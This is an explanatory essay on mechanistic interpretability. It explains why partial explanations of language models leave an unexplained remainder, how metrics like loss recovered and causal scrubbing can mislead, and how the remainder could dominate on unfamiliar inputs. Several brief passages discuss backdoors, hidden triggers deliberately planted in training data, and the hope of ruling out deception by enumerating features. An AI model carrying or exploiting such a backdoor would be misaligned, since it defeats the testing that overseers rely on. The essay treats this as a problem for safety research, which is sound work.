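# The unexplained remainder of a neural network's computation and prediction off-distribution

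## What is left unexplained when a neural network is partly understood?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the program performs well on examples, so nobody writes the individual steps of the calculation. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard, under which understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal.

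Most explanations of a neural network cover only part of its computation. Typically a researcher picks one behavior, collects example inputs, finds the parts of the network that matter most on those examples, and describes what those parts do, while the rest of the network still runs. The remainder is whatever computation a given explanation leaves out, so a better explanation of the same network has a smaller remainder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behavior and to a distribution of examples. Inputs unlike those examples are off-distribution, and on them a remainder that hardly mattered before might determine what the network does.

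### Inside a transformer language model

Most of the research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities.

The calculation begins by assigning each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector they started from:

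after attention = before + sum of the heads' outputs

after the MLP = after attention + MLP(after attention)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, since every layer reads from it and writes to it. The residual stream carries everything the layers pass to one another, explained or not, so it is not the same as the unexplained remainder, despite its name.

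An activation is any intermediate value the network computes on a particular input, such as the output of one neuron or the whole residual stream at one token. The weights, by contrast, stay fixed after training.

Researchers use loss to measure how well a language model predicts text. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of one, and ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, if it gave a probability of one half. If the average loss rises by 0.1 nats, the probability of the right token has fallen by roughly a tenth.

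### A circuit for one task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Over 100,000 generated examples, the model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

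Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to perform the task. It contains 26 attention heads, and the main ones work in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred.
2. S-Inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John".
3. Name Mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

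Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads suffice by ablating all the others. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input to see what the component contributes. Zero is an arbitrary choice because later components may depend on the output's usual level, so the researchers used each head's average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This average preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the clue about which name appears twice. With every head outside the circuit ablated this way, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

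That figure covers less of the network than it may seem to. The test ablated only attention heads and left the MLPs intact. When the researchers knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit traces how heads route a name through the sentence but leaves out what the MLPs contribute.

Ablation also revealed heads that do little on ordinary sentences. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these Backup Name Mover heads to the circuit. The finding shows that a component's contribution under one set of conditions can poorly predict its contribution under another. But the experiment disabled part of the network rather than giving it unfamiliar sentences, so it does not establish that the backup heads become active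 off-distribution.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used a harsher test in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from a sentence that calls for the opposite answer, one in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the network's behavior when run in its place. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. Such thresholds and percentages depend heavily on how they are computed, but all of them leave some of the model's performance unexplained.

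### Features, and the error they leave

Heads and neurons are awkward units of explanation because many of them have several unrelated functions, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Training can favor neurons with more than one meaning. In one toy calculation, a single on-off neuron helps predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the best achievable loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8 nats. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Another cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

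A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such combinations apart. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature is a direction in the space of activations. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, each v is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature on the given input. Nearly all the strengths are zero. The constant b is the same for every input. The last term, ε(x), is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the activation and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The equation is exact only because ε(x) is defined as this difference.

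The autoencoder leaves some error because its training gives up some accuracy for readability. Training penalizes both the size of the error and the total strength of the active features. More active features would allow a closer fit, but they would make the description longer and harder to understand. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small research model, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They kept it in their circuits as error nodes, which add back the missing amount so that the circuit's total matches the real model. Sharkey and colleagues consider this an inadequate solution because an error node holds everything the features miss and has no interpretation.

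An SAE describes the network's state at one point, but not how a layer turns one state into the next. To describe that step, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders, which have almost the same design as SAEs but a different target. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input, while a transcoder is trained to take an MLP's input x and reproduce the MLP's output. The transcoder's error is therefore MLP(x) − TC(x), where TC(x) is its output.

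The change of target matters for prediction. When one transcoder feature feeds directly into another in a later layer, its contribution is its activity on this input multiplied by a connection strength that is the same for all inputs. A researcher can read the connection strength from the weights without choosing any examples. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes these per-layer transcoders from cross-layer ones, whose features help predict the outputs of all later MLPs as well.

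Learned features may not always be the better units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) starts from a finding, from the same year, that circuits of raw neurons can, in some settings, be as sparse and as faithful as circuits of transcoder features. Raw neurons leave no reconstruction error because they are the network's own units. But they are harder to describe correctly, so switching to them may only move the unexplained remainder from the reconstruction error to the descriptions.

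### Three kinds of remainder

A partial explanation can therefore miss computation in three different places.

A partial explanation can leave out whole components or connections, such as the MLPs in the indirect object task. Another example comes from attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a particular output on a particular prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for language models at Anthropic. They took as given the attention patterns, which determine which tokens each head draws information from. One passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traced the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but did not show that attention went there because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt".

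The second kind is the reconstruction error, which some researchers call dark matter. It is the part of an activation that no active feature accounts for, even though the explanation covers that activation.

The third kind is computation inside a named component that the component's description misses. "Name Mover" is a fair label for a head that copies names in sentences about Mary and John. But Tigges and colleagues point out that nobody had characterized what these heads do across the full range of text, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do. Features have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature that a researcher might have labeled "say 'during'" covered only some of the contexts,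 for reasons the label doesn't capture. This kind of remainder is easy to overlook because the component is already named in the diagram and the missing computation leaves no error term.

### Missing computation and faulty tools

A large remainder may come from flaws in the tool used to study the network, rather than from anything mysterious in the network itself. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divides a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error into several parts. One part comes from absent features, which the network uses in its computation but the autoencoder has not yet learned. Another is encoder error, which arises when the autoencoder assigns the wrong strengths to features it has learned, and which reveals nothing new about the network.

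In an ordinary network, it is hard to tell whether something is left unexplained because of the network or because of the tool used to study it, since nobody has the right answer to compare with. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, so any mismatch between those vectors and the learned features is the tool's error. Of two standard tools, transcoders matched the true vectors better than SAEs did, with an average similarity 52.6% higher. Part of what an SAE misses in a real model is therefore probably an artifact of the SAE.

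Tools can also hide an unexplained remainder. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder could fit the training data with no error and still have learned a different function from the one the network computes. Its errors might then become large off-distribution.

### Prediction, and what it means for the remainder to dominate

People usually forecast what a network will do by behavioral extrapolation, which assumes that the network will keep behaving as it has so far. But any set of tests is finite, and a network might contain, for instance, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that no tester happens to try. Mechanistic prediction forecasts behavior from an account of the network's internal computation, in the hope that the forecast will hold where behavioral extrapolation fails.

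The indirect object circuit is a modest example. It finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, so the model may fail when both names are repeated, which its 99.3% success rate alone would not suggest. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day." The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. The researchers concede that such sentences could have been found without the circuit. They correctly predicted the direction of the change, but part of the mechanism remained unexplained, because the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis did not cover.

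Safety researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so guarantee the absence of dangerous behavior such as deception. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes this goal, called enumerative safety, as an "ambitious dream." Any feature missing from the list weakens the guarantee, and current lists are far from complete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

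The unexplained remainder is most worrying off-distribution, where there is no obvious reason to expect a remainder that was small in testing to stay small. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent the unexplained part of the computation, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

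Whether a remainder matters depends on more than its size. To test whether it matters on a given input, we can hold the explained part of the computation fixed at its values on that input and give the remainder values it takes on other inputs. If the output changes, the remainder dominates on the given input. The substituted values must be ones that really occur, because enough random noise would disrupt any network. Faithfulness tests apply the same idea to familiar data by replacing what lies outside the circuit and checking that the answer stays the same.

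An unexplained remainder of constant size can determine the model's answer on one sentence and not on another. In the indirect object task, the heads outside the circuit contribute about 0.46 of the average logit difference of 3.56. When the circuit alone favors "Mary" by 3.1, removing that contribution does not change the answer. But on a sentence where the circuit alone favored "John" by 0.3, adding the same 0.46 toward "Mary" would change the answer to "Mary".

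## What do figures such as "loss recovered" measure?

When a researcher reports that an explanation captures 87% or 98% of a model's performance, the figure usually comes from three runs. The first uses the intact model, the second replaces part of the computation with the explanation, and the third removes that part. The third run is the baseline and marks 0%, while the first marks 100%, so the same explanation scores higher when the baseline performs worse.

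### Loss recovered

For sparse autoencoders, researchers replace the activations at one point in the network with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper on smaller feature dictionaries, uses a common formula (*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)):

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 0 means it is no better than zeros, and a negative score means it is worse.

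Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 2.5 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations and to 12 when zeros replace them. The loss recovered is (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2), or 95%, but the extra 0.5 nats means that the probability of the right token has typically fallen by about 39%. If the researcher uses the average activation instead of zeros as the baseline, and the loss is then 7, the score becomes (7 − 2.5) / (7 − 2), or 90%. The missing share doubles from 5% to 10%, although the model and the autoencoder are the same.

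Setting the residual stream to zero is an especially lenient baseline, because it destroys everything the earlier layers have passed on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that even a very poor explanation can therefore score highly.

### Circuit faithfulness

The usual score for circuits has the same form:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

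Here m is the researcher's chosen measure of performance, such as the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated.

The indirect object circuit's 87% is its logit difference of about 3.1 divided by the full model's 3.56. This matches the formula if the two names have equal logits when everything is ablated, so that m(∅) is 0.

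Now suppose ablation means inserting activations from a sentence with the opposite answer. Replacing everything this way amounts to running the other sentence, so m(∅) is about −3.56. A circuit that left the model undecided, with m(C) = 0, would score 3.56 / 7.12, or 50%. A threshold of 80% would admit a circuit with a logit difference of 2.14, which is only 60% of the full model's. The inserted activations also push toward the wrong name, which makes any given logit difference harder for a circuit to reach. For both reasons, percentages from the two kinds of ablation are not comparable.

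### Fraction of variance unexplained

Loss and logit differences describe the model's output. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) describes how far a reconstruction is from the activation itself:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

In this formula, x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over all tokens in a sample. The baseline, a reconstruction that always returns the average, has an FVU of 1. Many researchers instead report 1 − FVU, called "variance explained" or R², as in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026).

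Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, found that people compute this fraction in at least three ways. Suppose one token's activation has a squared distance of 100 from the average and a squared error of 10, and another's has a squared distance of 4 and a squared error of 2. Dividing the total squared error by the total squared distance, as in the formula above, gives 12 / 104, or about 12%. Dividing for each token and then averaging gives (10% + 50%) / 2, or 30%, because tokens close to the average count for more. SAELens and SAEBench, two software packages for working with sparse autoencoders, used this per-token version when Heimersheim compared them. A third version computes the fraction separately for each dimension of the activation and averages the results.

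The choice of definition can change the figure as much as a real improvement would. In one of Heimersheim's tests, the same reconstructions explained 80% of the variance under one definition and 72% under another.

Those reconstructions came from clustering, not from a sparse autoencoder. Heimersheim sorted activations from Pythia-70M into 4,096 clusters and replaced each activation with the center of its cluster. Across two layers and two cluster counts, this crude method explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as ordinary sparse autoencoders, though the better ones often exceed 90%. Heimersheim did not take the result as evidence for or against sparse autoencoders, but it does mean that a high share of variance explained is weak evidence that the features are the ones the network uses.

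The size of an error doesn't determine how much it raises the model's loss. Gao and colleagues compared several autoencoder designs on GPT-2 small and found that errors of the same size raised the loss by different amounts. An error can raise the loss a lot if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on, but an equally large error has little effect in a direction they don't use.

### Why most of the loss is easy to recover

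Even with a fixed baseline, equal reductions in loss do not represent equal gains in understanding. *Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025) illustrates this with n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. A program can build such a model by counting, without training a network, yet statistics on sequences of up to three or four words account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and a large modern one.

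A model that gives 50,000 possible tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8 nats. If, for illustration, an n-gram model has a loss of 4 and a large language model has a loss of 2, the n-gram model recovers (10.8 − 4) / (10.8 − 2), or 77%. The other 23% must then include all the improvement that comes from knowledge of facts, long-range grammar and any ability to reason, and much of the difference between a good model and an excellent one is in the last few percent. Vaintrob notes that an n-gram model has a worse loss than even GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and suggests that something like a logarithmic scale better matches people's sense of a model's quality.

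An explanation should not necessarily aim for 100%. Networks contain noise from training and memorize individual examples, and Vaintrob considers it unreasonable to demand an account of every such detail. Some memorized material, such as an obscure quotation that fans have copied across the internet, even helps on new text. Vaintrob concludes that researchers always interpret a network at some level of precision, and that they should state which level.

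To make that level concrete, Vaintrob proposes deliberately worsening the model. An algorithm would search near the trained weights, combining training steps with random noise, until it found a typical set of weights with a chosen, higher loss. Mechanisms that take a lot of information to store but reduce the loss only slightly should disappear first. Researchers could then distinguish broad mechanisms from narrow ones by checking whether a proposed mechanism is still present in the worsened model.

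This is a sensible way to set aside trivia, but it is a problem for anyone worried about unfamiliar inputs. A mechanism that matters only in rare situations also barely lowers the average loss, so the procedure would tend to discard it along with the quotations.

### Loss restated as training compute

A loss can also be expressed as the amount of training compute needed to reach it. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% against the zero baseline. But inserting its reconstructions into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a language model trained with about 10% as much compute as GPT-4.

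Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report a similar measure, pretraining compute recovered, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They find the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss as the simplified version. If that point is a quarter of the way through training, the score is 25%.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights. Researchers applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. A second network estimates each component's importance on each input, from 0 to 1, so researchers can switch off the components that seem unnecessary. On average, the model needed 205 of roughly 10,000 active components at each token.

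The table gives their results without the small correction term that makes the components add up exactly. For comparison, the third column shows the loss recovered when the baseline is a model that gives equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary.

| What runs | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered from equal guessing | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
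| All components | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Less important components weakened at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

An explanation that recovers 96% of the loss on one scale thus recovers 8% of the training compute on the other. But the compute scale has its own distortions. Loss falls very slowly near the end of training, so a difference of 0.01 nats here lowers the score by more than a sixth. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that comparing two models assumes both used their training compute about equally well. They know of only one other method with a published figure of this kind, the GPT-4 autoencoder, which scores 10%. Their own scores of 8–27% with components switched off or weakened look favorable in comparison because they decomposed every layer,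 but their model is also far smaller.

A simplified model can have the same loss as a model early in training but different abilities, because what the explanation left out need not be what the early model has yet to learn.

### Causal scrubbing

The scores above test whether a set of components or features is enough to reproduce a model's performance, not whether a researcher has correctly described what each component does. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced causal scrubbing to test such descriptions. If a component carries only the information the researcher says it does, replacing its output with its output on another input that shares that information should make no difference.

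The procedure runs as follows:

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to the part of the network said to perform it.
2. The algorithm picks a reference input, whose correct answer it will use for scoring.
3. For each part in the diagram, it picks a random input that agrees with the reference on whatever that part supposedly computes, and takes the part's output from there.
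4. If the diagram also describes how that part gets its information, the algorithm repeats the swap one step further back, and so on toward the input.
5. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant receive their values from random inputs.
6. The algorithm computes the loss on the reference answer and averages it over many reference inputs.

Redwood's researchers tried this on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. It classified 99.99% of their random test strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. According to their explanation, two attention heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a third checks that each opening parenthesis has a matching closing one after it.

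If the reference is "(())", the two counting heads' outputs could come from "))((", which also has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the third head's output could come from "())", where the one opening parenthesis has a match. If the explanation were right, the network would still answer "balanced". This first version of the explanation recovered 88% of the loss. The counting heads also reacted to strings that begin with a closing parenthesis, such as "))((", and adding this to the explanation raised the score to 93%.

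The researchers then specified in more detail how the heads get their information from earlier layers. The combined explanation recovered 72%, with a loss of 1.22. Their baseline came from shuffling the network's answers among the strings, which gave a loss of 4.30:

loss recovered = 1 − (1.22 − 0.0003) / 4.30 = 72%

However, only 26% of the strings were balanced. Giving "balanced" a probability of 26% for every string would result in a loss of 0.573, less than half the explanation's loss. This constant guess would score 87% on the paper's scale. If it were the baseline, the explanation would score about −113%.

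The shuffled baseline has such a high loss because the network is nearly certain of its answers, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. The same confidence raises the scrubbed network's loss, although that network still classified 82% of the strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". One of the researchers agreed that the original write-up should have included the constant guess, but expected that adjusting the scrubbed network's confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. The explanation seems to contain real information about the network, but a score of 72% is a poor guide to how much.

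A false explanation can score above 100%. In one thought experiment, a model has to guess a random-looking bit. On easy questions, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. On hard questions, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and earns nothing. If the model is falsely explained as knowing the answers to hard questions, causal scrubbing replaces half of the hard questions with easy ones on which the model guessed the bit that the hard question requires. The scrubbed model therefore gets half of the hard questions right and averages 5 points on them, while the real model averages 0.

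Percentages from causal scrubbing are more useful for comparing versions of an explanation, as with the rise from 88% to 93%, than for judging a single version. One of the method's developers later admitted they had been wrong to think they knew what the percentages meant, and suggested checking explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that fool the network.

### Which inputs the shortfall falls on

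All these scores are averages, and different patterns of error can produce the same average. An explanation that adds 0.1 nats of loss at every token gets the same score as one that is perfect on 99% of tokens and adds 10 nats on the remaining 1%. On that 1%, the added loss corresponds to a fall in the probability of the right token by a factor of about 22,000.

The parenthesis checker shows how uneven the errors can be. One version of the explanation, which described the third head's check position by position, recovered 77% of the loss. The scrubbed network's loss averaged 0.97 overall but 3.61 on balanced strings, which made up about a quarter of the data and accounted for nearly all of the shortfall. The 77% figure does not show this imbalance, which the researchers found only by scoring balanced and unbalanced strings separately.

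Errors can also cancel in the average. If an explanation makes the right answer too likely on some inputs and too unlikely on others, its average loss may match the original model's even though the individual predictions differ. Comparing its predictions with the original model's on each input would reveal these differences, but only for inputs in the test set. Kinds of input missing from the test set don't affect the average, so even a score of 100% doesn't limit the error on them.

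## How could a remainder that is small in training become large elsewhere?

How well an explanation carries over to a new setting depends on how much more common the badly explained inputs become there.

Let e(x) be the disagreement between the explanation and the network on input x, such as the gap between their logits. P(x) is the probability of x in the tested data, and Q(x) is its probability in the new setting. Then

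average of e under Q = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · e(x) ≤ R × (average of e under P)

where R is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) for any input. The second step rewrites the new average as a weighted average over the tested data, an identity that *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies to a predictor's loss. The last step replaces every weight with the largest one. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a whole family of such bounds, and this one is its limiting case.

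The disagreement must never be negative, or errors in opposite directions could cancel, as they do in examples from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*.

The bound is useful for mild shifts. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the tested data and 20% of the new data, and nothing else changes. Then R is 20, and an average disagreement of 0.01 nats can rise to at most 0.2 nats.

The limit is useless where P is near zero. If an input has a probability of one in a trillion in the tested data but makes up 1% of the new data, R is ten billion, and the same 0.01 nats gives a limit of 100 million nats. If the input never occurs in the tested data, R is infinite. Long texts make this worse because the ratios multiply across tokens. If each token in a 20-token passage is twice as likely in the new setting, given the tokens before it, the whole passage is about a million times as likely.

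A better proof would not remove the problem, as Mansour and colleagues show by moving probability onto the inputs where the explanation fails. If the explanation gives the wrong answer on 0.1% of the tested inputs, and those inputs become 500 times as common while all the others become about half as common, it is wrong half the time, which is the most the bound allows. Another of their bounds uses an average of the ratio over the new data instead of its maximum. In the one-in-a-trillion example, that lowers the ratio from ten billion to 100 million, which is still far too large to help.

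The average under P is uncertain because researchers estimate it from a finite sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that n samples will almost always contain no instance of an event much rarer than one in n. Researchers therefore cannot use the sample to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A million tests without a disagreement imply, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in a million. If R is a million, the resulting limit is 300%, which does not rule out any possible rate.

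Averages also hide failures on inputs that the tests included, as with the parenthesis checker. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the indirect object circuit scored 95.6% for average faithfulness but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature that seemed important for the same task across the whole dataset but was involved only when the sentence introduced the two names in one of the two possible orders.

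The bound allows the disagreement to grow but does not show what inside a network would cause that. The disagreement could grow in at least four ways.

### Rare activation

Suppose an explanation leaves out a component that matters only when a certain trigger is present, which happens on one token in a million in training. The component lowers the loss on those tokens by 8 nats, making the correct token about 3,000 times as probable. Averaged over all tokens, its contribution is only 0.000008 nats. No published score for an explanation would show such a small difference. Yet the component determines the output wherever the trigger is present. If the trigger appears on one token in ten in a new setting, the average contribution rises to 0.8 nats, 100,000 times its value in training.

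Rare behavior of this kind is easy to find with enough computation. Wu and Hilton ran three small transformers on about four billion random inputs of each of eight types, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They picked out next-token predictions that occurred between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. A test with 65,536 inputs would almost never have found any of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still treats this range as out of reach for plain sampling, and adds that a widely used model will eventually produce its rare outputs even if the distribution of inputs doesn't change.

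The loss can shape a component into something elaborate only if the component activates during training. A ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, receives no corrections from the loss on examples where it outputs zero. If it outputs zero throughout training, whatever it does off-distribution is an accident. But a component need not activate often to be shaped by training. A trigger that appears once per million tokens appears a million times in a trillion tokens of training data, which may be plenty to learn from. Someone could also deliberately add a trigger to the training data.

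### Scale

A contribution can be present on every input and still be too small to notice. Take

y = 10u + 0.1v

where u and v vary independently, each with a variance of 1 in the tested data. The variance of y is 100 + 0.01, so an explanation that describes u and leaves out v misses only 0.01% of it. If an unfamiliar input sets v to 1,000 and leaves u near 1, v contributes 100 and u contributes 10.

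A value a thousand standard deviations from the average requires a very strange input, but milder shifts can also move a network's activity into directions that an explanation covers poorly. According to *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), a shift such as a change of language rotates the directions that a model actively uses away from those covered by its learned dictionary of features.

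*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a direction "dormant" if activations barely vary along it on the tested data, but moving along it would change the output. The researchers edited an MLP's activation along one partly dormant direction, using values from another input. This reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas replacing the MLP's entire activation changed it by only 8%. The edit had activated a pathway that neither input used on its own. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that such an edit is never larger than the ordinary difference between the two activations. So dormant pathways exist in real models, and activating them doesn't take extreme values. But the researchers activated this one by editing the model's internal state, and nobody has shown that a text input would do the same.

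In most transformers, normalization layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention layer or MLP, which keeps contributions from growing without limit. RMSNorm, a common version, divides each entry by the vector's root mean square and then multiplies it by a learned weight.

To see the effect, let 10u and 0.1v be the two entries of a vector, and ignore the learned weights:

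| Input | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | (10, 0.1) | (1.41, 0.014) |
| u = 1, v = 1,000 | (10, 100) | (0.14, 1.41) |

Normalization limits the size of the unexplained entry, which can no longer reach 100, but not its share. The unexplained entry is still ten times as large as the explained one, which has shrunk to a tenth of its usual size.

Large entries shrink the others in trained models too. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found entries above 1,000 in the residual stream of Qwen3-235B, a large language model. They also found that entries of this kind, which are consistently far larger than the rest, tend to have very small learned weights, such as 0.006 where the average is about 1. These entries therefore add little to the normalized vector themselves, and mainly act by shrinking everything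 else. Suppose one entry accounts for a fraction r of the vector's length, and its weight is at most ε times the largest weight. The normalized vector's size is then at most

(largest weight) × √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

With r = 0.99 and ε = 0.006, the square root is 0.14. An explanation that omits such an entry because its direct contribution is small also misses its effect on every other entry.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) is a theoretical study of idealized, infinitely wide networks. Without normalization, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit as inputs move away from the data. A single layer norm, a close relative of RMSNorm, keeps the expected output bounded everywhere. Small real networks behaved similarly, with outputs that continued the trend at the edge of the training data when there was no layer norm and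 leveled off when there was one.

The guaranteed bound increases with the number of training examples and may be very loose, and an output within it can still be wrong. The guarantee also depends on how training arrived at the weights. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a network with layer norm can fit its training data as well as possible and still have arbitrarily large outputs on other inputs.

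Activity inside a network often shrinks on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on seven image datasets and one text dataset, networks' predictions moved toward a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input. In the image networks examined in detail, unfamiliar inputs matched the directions used by the later layers' weights less well. The signal faded from layer to layer until fixed terms, called biases, dominated the output.

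This is the best evidence against expecting growth by default, although adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors, were an exception. A partial explanation could still become inaccurate. If it covered the signal but left out the biases, it would miss what determines the output on inputs where the signal fades.

### Cancellation

A remainder can be small in training because two large contributions cancel. Suppose one unexplained component adds 6 to the logit of some token and another subtracts 5.9. Together they add 0.1, which raises the token's odds by about 10%, so an explanation that omits both still predicts the output closely. If the second component is inactive on an unfamiliar input, the remainder becomes 6, which multiplies the token's odds by about 400.

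Real transformers contain cancellation on this scale. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examined a four-layer transformer in which one early attention head adds information to the residual stream and six heads in a later layer remove 90.7% of it.

The removal is mostly a response to what the early head wrote. When the researchers prevented the six later heads from reading that head's output, 91% of the output remained after their layer, compared with 12% normally. If the early head stopped writing on an unfamiliar input, most of the removal would stop too, and little would be left over. But if the early head kept writing and the later heads failed to respond, nearly all of its output would stay in the residual stream, as it did in the experiment.

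*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that a head in GPT-2 small responds similarly. The head lowers a token's score when earlier layers predict that token and it has already appeared in the text. This corrects overconfident copying, and the head has nothing to suppress when the earlier layers don't copy.

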